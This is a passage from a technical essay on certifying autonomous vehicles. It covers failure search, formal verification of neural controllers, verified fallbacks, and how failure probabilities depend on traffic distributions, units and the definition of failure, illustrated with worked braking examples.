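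The researchers compared random sampling with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based failure sampling uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new samples resembling its training examples. The researchers started with 500 random sequences of sensor errors, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together and trained the model on them. They then drew 500 new sequences from the model and trained it again. This method is meant to produce a varied set of failures, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely one.

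| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

None of the three percentages is the planner's failure probability. The 94.6% measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions. During tuning, changing one setting of the learning algorithm moved this share from 96% to 3%, with the same lorry and traffic. The 3.1% is the success rate of a sampler designed to favour dangerous errors. Random sampling draws errors at their assumed frequency, but 2,000 runs are too few to exclude a small failure probability. A planner that fails on average once in 10,000 runs would have an 82% chance of completing all 2,000 without a failure.

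Adaptive stress testing did not find the most likely failures, since diffusion-based sampling found failures with far higher log-likelihoods. The study reports that the collisions from adaptive stress testing tended to follow a similar pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. The learned opponent also added errors just before impact that were not needed to cause the collision.

The same study illustrates premise 2. The researchers also tested a simple textbook driver model with random sampling, and it crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the other planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs. Both planners have failures, so a test for the existence of failures can't distinguish them. Their crash rates under random sampling leave little doubt that the other planner handles this scenario better.

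### The uses of a found failure

Engineers can use a single failing run to find a design fault. The collisions at the pedestrian crossing revealed the rule that ignored people at the kerb. In the lorry study, diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions. In four of them, the lorry would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which its brakes could not do, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. They also sorted 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns of sensor error, giving engineers specific problems to fix. Replaying these patterns in the same and similar scenarios caused crashes again.

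A failing run also disproves any claim that the system never fails, and later successful tests cannot restore that claim. Some recall rules require a manufacturer to act on a single defect. In a safety case, a discovered failure is a defeater, which means a reason to doubt the argument.

Known failures can even justify rejecting a system because its failure probability is too high. Suppose a tester shows that the 15 m follower crashes whenever the leader brakes at between 8 and 9 m/s², and that 1 manoeuvre in 10,000 falls within that range. The failure probability is then at least 1 in 10,000, whatever other failures exist. If the acceptance threshold is 1 in a million, the certifier can reject the car without searching further. Approval is harder because it requires an upper limit on the failure probability, which a list of known failures can't provide.

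Known failures show where to look when estimating how often a system fails. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) consider failures that need both a rare input and a rare course of events after it. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, ordinary sampling needs about a million runs to produce one failure. Their method multiplies the probability of each scenario by a factor that grows with a learned danger score. They prove that this makes failures more frequent in the sample if failing runs tend to score higher than safe ones.

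Because the factor is known, an analyst can correct for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. The correction recovers probabilities under the model that generated the scenarios. Khandait and colleagues point out that their search works even if this model is not faithful to the real system, but an estimate of failure probability requires a faithful model. The estimate also requires samples from every important part of the failure set. An analyst who sampled only around the one pattern that adaptive stress testing favoured in the lorry study could miss the other ways of crashing and underestimate the probability of failure.

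## Proving that no failure exists

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no failure exists in a model of the system. If engineers could do this for a complete car and its surroundings, premise 1 would be false for that car, and a certifier could approve it without estimating any probability.

The case for proof is strongest where failures have to be extremely rare, because testers need more runs as the acceptable failure probability shrinks, whereas a proof covers every circumstance in the model, however rare. A proof also doesn't require knowing the operational distribution. If drivers brake harder next year, an estimate based on last year's traffic will be out of date, but a proof that covers every braking rate will still hold. Another engineer can also check a proof without having to trust whoever chose the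 tests.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out a further advantage in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*: a program's probability of being free of faults, q in the earlier formula for conventional software, is a lower bound on its chance of running without failure for any length of time. Verifying a learned controller is an attempt to raise its q above zero.

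### Bounding a network's output

A trained neural network is a long formula with fixed numbers in it. In the most common type, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To show how a proof about such a formula works, take a tiny network that sets a car's braking from the gap x to the car ahead, in metres. It has two hidden units:

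h₁ = max(0, x − 10) and h₂ = max(0, x − 12),

braking = 6 − h₁ + h₂ (in m/s²).

Suppose engineers want to prove that the car brakes at 3 m/s² or more at every gap from 10 to 14 m. Tests can cover only some of these gaps, but interval arithmetic covers them all at once. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The braking therefore lies between 6 − 4 + 0 = 2 m/s² and 6 − 0 + 2 = 8 m/s².

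A lower bound of 2 neither proves the property nor reveals a failure. The first unit reaches 4 only at a gap of 14 m, where the second is at 2, and interval arithmetic does not account for this connection. Splitting the range reduces the error.

| Gap (m) | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 4 to 6 |
| 12 to 13 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 5 |
| 13 to 14 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |

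The braking is at least 3 m/s² in every piece, which completes the proof. An exact method would instead consider each combination of units switched on or off. Above 12 m both units are on and the formula simplifies to a constant 4 m/s², so the true minimum is 4 m/s². With n units there are up to 2^n combinations, or about 10^90 for 300 units. Verification tools rule out most of them early, but in the worst case the number to check still grows exponentially with n.

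The first well-known success was with networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version of the system used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The solver also found inputs for which other desired properties failed. These results concern a network's advice at one moment, so they do not prove that two aircraft stay apart, which also depends on how both move afterwards.

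### Following the closed loop

Engineers can use reachability analysis to prove properties of a system's motion. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes it as computing, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for all of those time steps.

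For a small example, let a follower aim for a gap of 30 m, and let e be its deviation from that target in metres. Once a second the controller corrects half of the deviation it measures, and the measurement is wrong by some amount v of at most 1 m:

next e = e − ½(e + v).

If the car starts within 4 m of its target, its deviation is at most ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 m after one second, 1.75 m after two and 1.375 m after three. The gap stays above 26 m after the start, whatever the sequence of measurement errors.

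A cruder calculation treats the two appearances of e in the formula as unrelated, which allows a deviation of up to 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 m after one second. Repeating it gives about 37 m after five seconds, enough to raise a false alarm about a collision. To limit this growth, Geng and colleagues represent each set by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. This representation keeps track of how quantities depend on each other, but some overestimation still accumulates over a long run.

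A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time with a single check. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
- From any state where B is zero or less, the next state also has B at zero or less.

A run that meets these conditions can never reach an unsafe state. For the follower, B(e) = e² − 16 works because it is zero or less for every starting deviation up to 4 m and is 884 at −30 m, the deviation that means a collision. From any deviation up to 4 m, the next one is at most 2.5 m, so B stays below zero. The induction proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses the same idea. So does the fortiss white paper, which expresses the safety of emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in the safe set S leads to a state in S.

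Finding a suitable B is the hard part. For a complex controller, it can take a long computer search, and the system may still be safe even if the search fails. The certificate also depends on the limit on measurement errors. The follower's certificate holds for errors up to 4 m, but the error may have no limit if a detector misses the car ahead entirely.

### Obstacles to larger proofs

A closed-loop analysis can take days. Geng and colleagues tested two systems, one of which is a standard simulated task in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to gain momentum on the opposite slope. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units controls the car. Computing the reachable sets for 90 steps from a narrow range of starting positions took between 96 and 283 hours with their method, depending on the settings, and about 48 hours with a simpler treatment of measurement errors. Much of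 the extra time came from branching. Their method assumes different error limits in different regions, so whenever a set of possible states straddles a boundary, the analysis has to follow each part separately.

The researchers analyzed only the controller and the car's motion this way. A second network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images, and they replaced it with a limit on its error. To include it, they would have needed a formula for the camera image in every state. They explain that physical models of cameras and laser scanners are manageable but miss effects such as reflected rays. Learned image generators can reproduce such effects, but they are hard to verify, and nobody knows how well they match the real environment. Faster computers would help with branching, but the researchers would still lack a reliable model of what the camera will see.

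Some vehicles and robots now use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, to interpret scenes and plan. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that applying formal verification directly to these models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend focusing proofs on components whose correct behaviour can be stated precisely and checked independently.

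### The assumptions behind a proof

A proof concerns a model, so a certifier also needs reasons to believe that the model fits the machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this relationship as

(model satisfies the guarantee) and (assumptions hold) ⇒ (real system satisfies the guarantee).

A review of 104 research papers published between 2014 and 2024 collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by its subject. Of the labels on assumptions, 53.8% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but papers that claimed it seldom stated what their perception systems had to achieve. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states.

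Given these figures, a certifier can't rely on a published proof to list everything it depends on. We can't conclude from them that engineers of real products neglect these matters, because the labelling was manual and Li and colleagues note that page limits may explain some omissions.

One of the papers they cite as a good example explicitly assumes that no more than k out of any m consecutive measurements are missing, and proves safety under that assumption. A similar condition would suit the braking example. With the leader braking at 6 m/s², an engineer can prove that the 15 m follower avoids a collision if its detector never misses more than seven images in a row. The engineer then doesn't need to estimate how often the controller fails, but still needs to estimate how often the detector breaks this condition.

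### A possibly perfect second channel

A proof can be useful even if it covers only a small part of the machine. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults. It had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). A much simpler hard-wired system works alongside it, and either can shut the reactor down.

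It would be wrong to multiply the two systems' failure probabilities. A demand that defeats one is more likely to be a difficult one, and so more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different number for the simple channel, B: the probability that it is not perfect. "Perfect" means that it will never commit a critical failure, however long it operates. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, then

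P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

A and B can both fail only if B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the probability that both fail is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once p_A and p_B are known, because whether B's developers left a fault in it does not affect which demand comes next. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

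The product depends on several conditions.

- Either channel can make the machine safe on its own, with little extra machinery connecting the two.
- The critical properties used to judge B are the right ones. A proof that B meets a mistaken specification does not make it perfect.
- Successive demands are independent. Zhao and colleagues count a complete reactor incident as one demand, rather than each cycle of the control software.
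- The assessor knows p_A and p_B, or allows for a connection between the uncertainties about them.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an assessor considers it equally likely that the task is easy, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or hard, with p_A = 0.002 and p_B = 0.02. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.1 in 100,000. The correct figure is the average of the two products, 2.0 in 100,000, which is higher because both channels are more likely to fail when the task is hard.

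Evidence about p_B has to come mainly from simplicity and analysis, such as a formal proof that the software meets its specification. Tests alone are weak evidence of perfection, since a program with a tiny failure probability would pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore also consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is below some small value ε. If p_B is the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

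ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

For a reactor with 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails. With this ε and the p_A and p_B from the reactor example, the bound for the pair is about 1.1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from ε. A stricter target for the pair would require a much smaller ε.

### A verified fallback for a learned controller

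The same reasoning can apply to a learned controller with a simple backup. Zheng and colleagues describe a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a verified safe one when it detects danger. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the two-channel argument to real-time systems, where the complex channel has a failure rate.

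For a car, a demand could be any situation in which the controller must act to avoid a collision. If the learned controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the fallback has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in a million. The conditions are harder to meet than they were for the reactor, for three reasons.

If the fallback relies on the same camera and detector as the learned controller, it will not respond to a vehicle the detector misses, even if its code is flawless. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident in which a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings on an Airbus A330 had no independent backup. An assessor would have to add a separate term for failures of the shared sensing. If the detector misses the vehicle for too long on 1 demand in 100,000, this term adds 10 in a million to the total bound, raising it from 1 to 11 in a million. Giving the fallback its own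 simple sensor, such as radar, would reduce this term.

The fallback also has to act in time. In the braking example, a follower needs a gap of 21.1 m to avoid hitting a leader that brakes at 9 m/s². If the learned controller has already closed the gap to 15 m, no fallback with the same brakes and reaction time can prevent the collision. The monitor must intervene while the gap is still at least 21.1 m.

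Lastly, the fallback must not cause crashes. A reactor is safe once it has shut down, but a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a second channel can reduce missed interventions while increasing unwanted ones, and extend their analysis to cover both.

A verified fallback greatly reduces how reliable the learned controller needs to be. But even if all these conditions hold, the bound still contains p_A, so someone has to estimate how often the learned controller fails.

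### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

Another way to combine the two approaches is to divide up the circumstances instead of the machine. The method in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) proves as much of a program's input space safe as it can, then runs random tests only in the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a single call to a solver proves safe 99.43% of the inputs that occur in use. A test drawn from the remaining 0.57% is 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

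A partial proof removes the most test runs when the threshold is strict. Let w be the share of actual use that the proof does not cover and τ the highest acceptable failure probability. Ray and Thakkar calculate that 95% confidence requires about 3/τ failure-free runs with tests alone, but only about 3w/τ when testing is limited to the part the proof does not cover. For a threshold of 10^-9, a proof that covers all but one thousandth of actual use reduces three billion runs to three million. If w is smaller than τ, no tests are necessary.

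For example, the stopping-distance formula proves that the follower with a 30 m gap avoids a collision whenever the leader brakes at less than 15 m/s². If leaders exceed that rate in 1 manoeuvre out of 10 million, as assumed earlier, the failure probability is at most 1 in 10 million. A certifier with a threshold of 1 in a million would not need to test the controller. But this bound depends on knowing how often leaders brake that hard, and Ray and Thakkar likewise assume that the input distribution is known exactly.

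Their figures of three billion and three million are calculated, and their experiments were smaller. They tested the combined method on 126 small programs from a software verification competition, using an invented input distribution. It gave an exact answer for 59 programs, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. Its intervals were narrower than those from plain random sampling on 64 programs and wider on the other 62. None of the programs was a neural network. To apply the method to a camera-based detector, engineers would first need a way to prove large groups of images safe and to measure how often the remaining images occur.

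Geng and colleagues instead measure perception errors statistically and use the result in a proof about the rest of the loop. Their method is conformal prediction, which derives a limit on future errors from past ones. In the simplest version, engineers record a set of runs, note the largest perception error in each and sort these values. With 1,500 runs and a target of 95%, the limit is the 1,426th smallest value. The errors in a new run under the same conditions all stay within this limit with a probability of at least 95%. The reachability analysis then assumes errors up to this limit, so its sets contain the new run with at least the same probability.

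Their refinement sets separate error limits for different regions of the state space, because blurred images, for example, may cause larger errors in some positions than in others. With seven regions, the reachable sets in the hill-climbing task were about 21% smaller in total than with the best version of an earlier method whose limits varied with time. On 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2% of the time.

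A 95% guarantee is far weaker than a certifier of cars or aircraft would want. A run that exceeds the error limit does not necessarily fail, but the proof does not cover it. To reduce the probability of exceeding the limit to 10^-9, conformal prediction would need about a billion recorded runs, because with fewer it cannot set a finite limit at that level. The proof makes the data more useful, but certifiers would still need evidence about rare perception errors.

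### Parts that can do without a failure estimate

The best candidates for proof are parts with few numerical inputs and a clear rule for correct behavior. They include the logic that keeps a safe distance, a small learned controller that receives speeds and positions, and the monitor and fallback for a larger network. For these parts, an assessor can ask how likely the proof or its specification is to contain a mistake, instead of how often the part fails.

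Nobody has a complete formula for camera-based perception, the behaviour of other road users, or the condition of brakes and road surfaces. A proof about the rest of the machine therefore has to assume something about each, and the certifier needs to know how often each assumption fails. The certifier of a whole machine can do without these failure rates only if its builders can physically enforce the assumptions, as they nearly can for a robot arm in a locked cage with a mechanical limit on its reach.

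## Defining the failure probability

Premise 3 is that acceptable systems differ from unacceptable ones in how often they fail and how badly. "How often" sounds like a property of the machine, but it also depends on where and how people use it. With disturbances x, a run f(x), a safety property ψ and a density p(x), the failure probability is

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx.

The integral adds up the density over the failure set. It is undefined until someone has chosen the property ψ, the unit, and the operational distribution p. The property determines what counts as a failure, and the unit is the stretch of operation that a single x describes.

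Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use this definition with a driving scenario as the unit. They interpret the failure probability as the share of failures in an endless series of scenarios, each drawn independently from the operational distribution.

### The same car in two kinds of traffic

The follower that keeps a gap of 15 m hits its leader when the leader brakes harder than 7.06 m/s². If the leader's hardest braking in a braking event follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² (illustrative numbers, like all the braking figures that follow), this limit is 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability is about 2.5 in 100,000 events. In gentler traffic, with a mean of 2.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s², the limit is 5.70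 standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability is about 6 in a billion. The failure probability is thus about 4,000 times lower in the gentler traffic, even though the car and its failure set are the same.

Both kinds of traffic can occur within one operational design domain, so naming the domain does not determine the failure probability. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that stays in one city. Its software and the road network don't change between winter and summer, but the frequency of rain, darkness, glare and dense traffic does. In the paper's numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The paper describes each season by a distribution over scenarios, because a list of possible scenarios would be the same for both.

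Some comparisons hold for every distribution. Any braking rate that makes a car following at 30 m fail also makes one following at 15 m fail, so the first car can't fail more often than the second, however hard people tend to brake. Usually, though, neither failure set contains the other. If one car fails mainly in rain and another mainly in low sun, which is safer depends on the climate.

### What counts as a failure

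If any contact between the cars counts as a failure, the 15 m follower fails in 2.5 out of 100,000 events in the first kind of traffic. If a certifier counts only impacts above 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), which happen when the leader brakes harder than 8 m/s², the same car's failure probability is about 3 in 10 million, 86 times lower.

The failure rate of human drivers also depends on which events count as failures. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that estimated one crash per 15,414 miles and one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. The paper also criticises the study's methods, which may have inflated both rates. For the United States as a whole, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and a fatality rate of about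 1.34 per 100 million miles, so the crash rate is more than 150 times the fatality rate.

What counts as a failure also affects comparisons between machines and people. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an analysis of 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis found that their injury crash rate was 80% below the human benchmark, but their police-reported crash rate was only 55% below it.

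Some failures differ in kind as well as in severity. A monitor that can override a car's planner may fail to intervene when it should, or may brake for no reason. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. Someone who sees only the total knows that the monitor erred four times, but not how many of those errors were failures to intervene. The paper shows that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

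To count unnecessary interventions, an analyst also has to reconstruct what the car and the other drivers would have done without them, so the count depends on the model used for the reconstruction. If the monitor brakes and nothing goes wrong, the safe outcome doesn't prove that the braking was needed.

A single severity-weighted average, such as the residual risk defined by He et al., avoids a sharp line between failures and successes. But it requires deciding how many bumps are as bad as one death, and a fleet's extra death could then be offset by fewer bumps. A certifier who wants to count bumps and deaths separately can define a failure probability for each level of harm.

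### The unit

Suppose that a car encounters two braking events per mile, that a typical trip is 5 miles and that its average speed is 30 mph. A failure probability of 2.5 in 100,000 events is then about one failure per 40,000 events, 20,000 miles, 4,000 trips or 670 hours. Anyone who knows these exposure figures can convert between the four rates.

When cars differ in exposure, the choice of unit can reverse their ranking. A second car might fail in one event out of 30,000 but choose quieter roads, where it meets only one event per mile. It would fail more often per event than the first car but less often per mile, once in 30,000 miles instead of once in 20,000. Passengers have reason to care about the figure per mile or trip, because it includes the benefit of avoiding difficult situations. Engineers who want to improve the braking software need the figure per event.

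The unit also determines which statistical model fits. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a probability per trial, such as a trip or scenario, from a rate per mile or hour of continuous driving. The simplest models assume that the probability is constant and that outcomes are independent from one unit to the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes this assumption for miles. Salako and Muhammad make it for single decisions by the monitor, but acknowledge that it is only approximate because successive decisions are not independent. Misses in successive camera images are not independent either, so a complete encounter with another vehicle is a better unit than an image.

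Failures and exposure must refer to the same driving. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and dividing city crashes by motorway miles gives a meaningless rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites RAVE, a checklist for studies of automated driving, under which researchers should match failures and exposure by geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain.

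### Chance and ignorance

A single probability can combine two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for natural variability and epistemic uncertainty for a lack of knowledge. Traffic and weather can involve both, because they vary from day to day and engineers may also have modelled or tested them inadequately. More data can reduce the epistemic uncertainty about how often it rains, but not the natural variability of the rain.

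In the braking example, chance is the variation in b from one event to the next. There is also ignorance if the certifier doesn't know which of the two kinds of traffic the car will meet. If both seem equally likely, the probability of a collision in the next event is the average of the two figures, about 1.2 in 100,000.

This average is misleading for a fleet that will go through a million events. It implies 12 collisions, but the fleet will have either about 25 or almost certainly none, because every car drives in the same traffic. If the acceptance threshold is 1 in 100,000, it is more useful to report that the fleet has a 50% chance of exceeding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate ignorance from chance by treating the failure probability as an unknown quantity, with a distribution that represents the assessor's beliefs about it. A confidence bound also separates them, but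 without assigning a probability to each possible value.

### Averages and the conditions behind them

The failure probability for a whole operational design domain is an average over conditions. If the conditions fall into classes, such as dry and wet roads, Zhao and colleagues write it as

P_fail = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ,

where θᵢ is the failure probability in class i and wᵢ is the share of operation in that class.

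Suppose that 5% of braking events happen on wet roads, where the follower can brake at only 4.5 m/s² instead of 6. It then collides whenever the leader exceeds 5.07 m/s². If leaders brake as hard as in the first kind of traffic, whatever the weather, the follower fails in 1.9% of wet events and the average is

0.000025 × 0.95 + 0.019 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 1,000.

The average failure probability describes neither dry nor wet roads well. The car fails about once in 40,000 events on dry roads and about once in 50 on wet roads. Wet roads account for about 98% of the failures, so the average nearly doubles if the share of events on wet roads rises from 5% to 10%.

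Driverless taxis also have different crash records in different places. An older edition of Waymo's published safety data lists 0.05 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.10 in San Francisco, with 0.06 overall, counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed in a Waymo car. These rates are based on few crashes, so part of the difference could be luck. But if the difference is real, moving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would raise the fleet's average rate without any change to the software.

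An average can also hide differences between groups of people at risk. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its human benchmark, and 84% fewer that injured cyclists. A certifier may want a separate limit for each group. Whether a good average can justify a higher risk for one group is a question about risk acceptance.

Narrower classes of driving describe a car's risk more precisely but contain less evidence. Salako and Muhammad use the term "operational slice" for a combination of conditions, such as a signalised junction in a city, by day, on a dry road, at 10 to 15 m/s and with one software version. A fleet that has driven millions of miles may have few in that slice and none in the corresponding slice at night.

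### Where the distribution comes from

Traffic recordings are the most direct source. In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large American field trial, instrumented vehicles recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later labelled the road layout, lighting and weather. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used this database to model how people change lanes. Its simulations indicate that crashes are so rare that estimating the simulated car's crash rate would have taken about 47 million miles of ordinary driving, while estimating its rate of milder lane-change conflicts would have taken 45,000 miles.

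A recording shows only what drivers did in the situations it captured. To simulate other situations, researchers can train models of drivers on it. O'Kelly and colleagues did this with recordings of highway traffic. They trained one neural network to steer and accelerate like the recorded drivers, and a second to distinguish the first network's output from the recordings. The first was trained to make that distinction harder. Because real drivers differ, they trained several driver models this way, fitted a distribution to them and sampled new drivers from it.

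Where data are missing, experts use their judgement, as with the worst-case sensor errors in the lorry study. A deliberately pessimistic choice like this can support an upper limit on the failure probability, but it is not an estimate of what happens on the road.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* that the usual accuracy figure for a learned classifier assumes the test set matches actual use, which it rarely does. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a set of test scenarios matches operation. The result is a range because engineers can only infer the operational distribution from limited data.

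### Rare events and a changing world

Failures of a good car happen in the tail of the distribution, where recordings contain few or no events. The logistic distribution is bell-shaped, much like the normal, but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it makes the follower's failure probability 26 times higher. A recording of 1,000 braking events would have a 98% chance of containing none above 7.06 m/s² under the normal distribution and a 53% chance under the logistic. An analyst who sees no such event therefore can't tell from the tail which distribution applies.

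The error grows with further extrapolation. Under the normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a leader would decelerate at more than 15 m/s² about twice in 10^33 events. Leaders actually exceed 15 m/s² far more often because some run into stationary lorries, and the frequency of such collisions cannot be estimated from any number of ordinary braking events.

The distribution also shifts over time, and Zhao and colleagues give new roads and roadworks as examples. Even a small shift matters when failures are rare, because the tail changes much faster than the mean. If leaders brake 0.2 m/s² harder on average, the failure probability rises 2.3-fold in the first kind of traffic and 4.2-fold in the second.

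The simplest reply to both problems is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the calculation with other plausible assumptions.

| Leader's hardest braking (m/s²) | Failure probability per event |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 2.5, standard deviation 0.8 | 6 in a billion |
| Normal, mean 2.7, standard deviation 0.8 | 25 in a billion |
| Normal, mean 3.0, standard deviation 1.0 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
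| Normal, mean 3.2, standard deviation 1.0 | 5.7 in 100,000 |
| Logistic, mean 3.0, standard deviation 1.0 | 6.3 in 10,000 |

The results span a factor of about 100,000. The car meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000 in every row, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it passes in two rows and fails in three, so the certifier has to learn more about traffic before deciding.

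### The worst case over a family of distributions

A more systematic approach is to calculate the highest failure probability that any distribution in a chosen family would produce. Researchers call this a distributionally robust bound and the family an ambiguity set. The set often contains every distribution within some distance of a best guess, called the nominal distribution. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) uses worst-case probabilities over such sets to plan robot motion.

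In the braking example, the leader's braking initially follows a normal distribution with mean 3 m/s² and standard deviation 1 m/s², and it can change by an average of 0.01 m/s² per event. In the worst distribution, all of that change falls on drivers who already brake close to the limit. Every leader who would have braked at between 5.4 and 7.06 m/s² now brakes just above 7.06 m/s². Fewer than 1 event in 100 changes, but the failure probability rises about 300-fold, from 0.0025% to 0.77%.

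Enlarging the set soon makes the bound useless. The two kinds of traffic are about 0.5 m/s² apart by this measure. A set centred on the gentler one and just wide enough to include the other gives a worst-case failure probability of about 15%, although neither kind of traffic produces more than 2.5 failures in 100,000 events. The bound is this high because the set also contains distributions in which one driver in seven brakes at exactly the rate that makes the car fail.

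Analysts can exclude such cases by choosing a more structured family. If they allow only normal distributions with a mean of 2.5 to 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1, the worst case is 2.5 in 100,000. But this family excludes the logistic distribution, and would understate the risk if braking had a heavy tail. *L1-DRAC* (2025), a paper on robust control, argues that a suitable ambiguity set may not exist or be known for the systems it considers. Analysts can use statistical methods to choose a set that probably contains the distribution behind a given recording, but these methods can't predict how much next year's traffic will differ. Robust bounds still improve on a single assumed distribution, because a range of distributions is easier to defend than one.

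Old evidence can remain useful after conditions shift if there is reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They take the least favourable belief that fits these figures. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this gives 84.4% confidence that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 90%, roughly as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little.

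The 90% figure depends partly on the smaller share of adverse scenarios in summer. If the car also fails in conditions that nobody listed as adverse, it may not fail less often in summer.

### Drivers who react to the machine

Recordings of human traffic show how people drive around other people. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no information about how people behave around automated cars. Drivers may cut in front of a car more often if it leaves large gaps and always gives way. Lengthening the gap to prevent one kind of crash can therefore change the distribution as well as the failure set.

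A model can include such reactions by letting the probability of each disturbance depend on the current situation, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) does. The chance that a neighbour cuts in could then grow with the gap. However, these probabilities have to come from observing people near automated cars. By June 2026, Waymo's listed driverless mileage for five areas totalled about 271 million miles, so such observations now exist for those places. They may not apply to another manufacturer's car that drives differently, or to the same cars once people have got used to them. This is one reason to keep monitoring a system in use.

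### A narrower operational design domain

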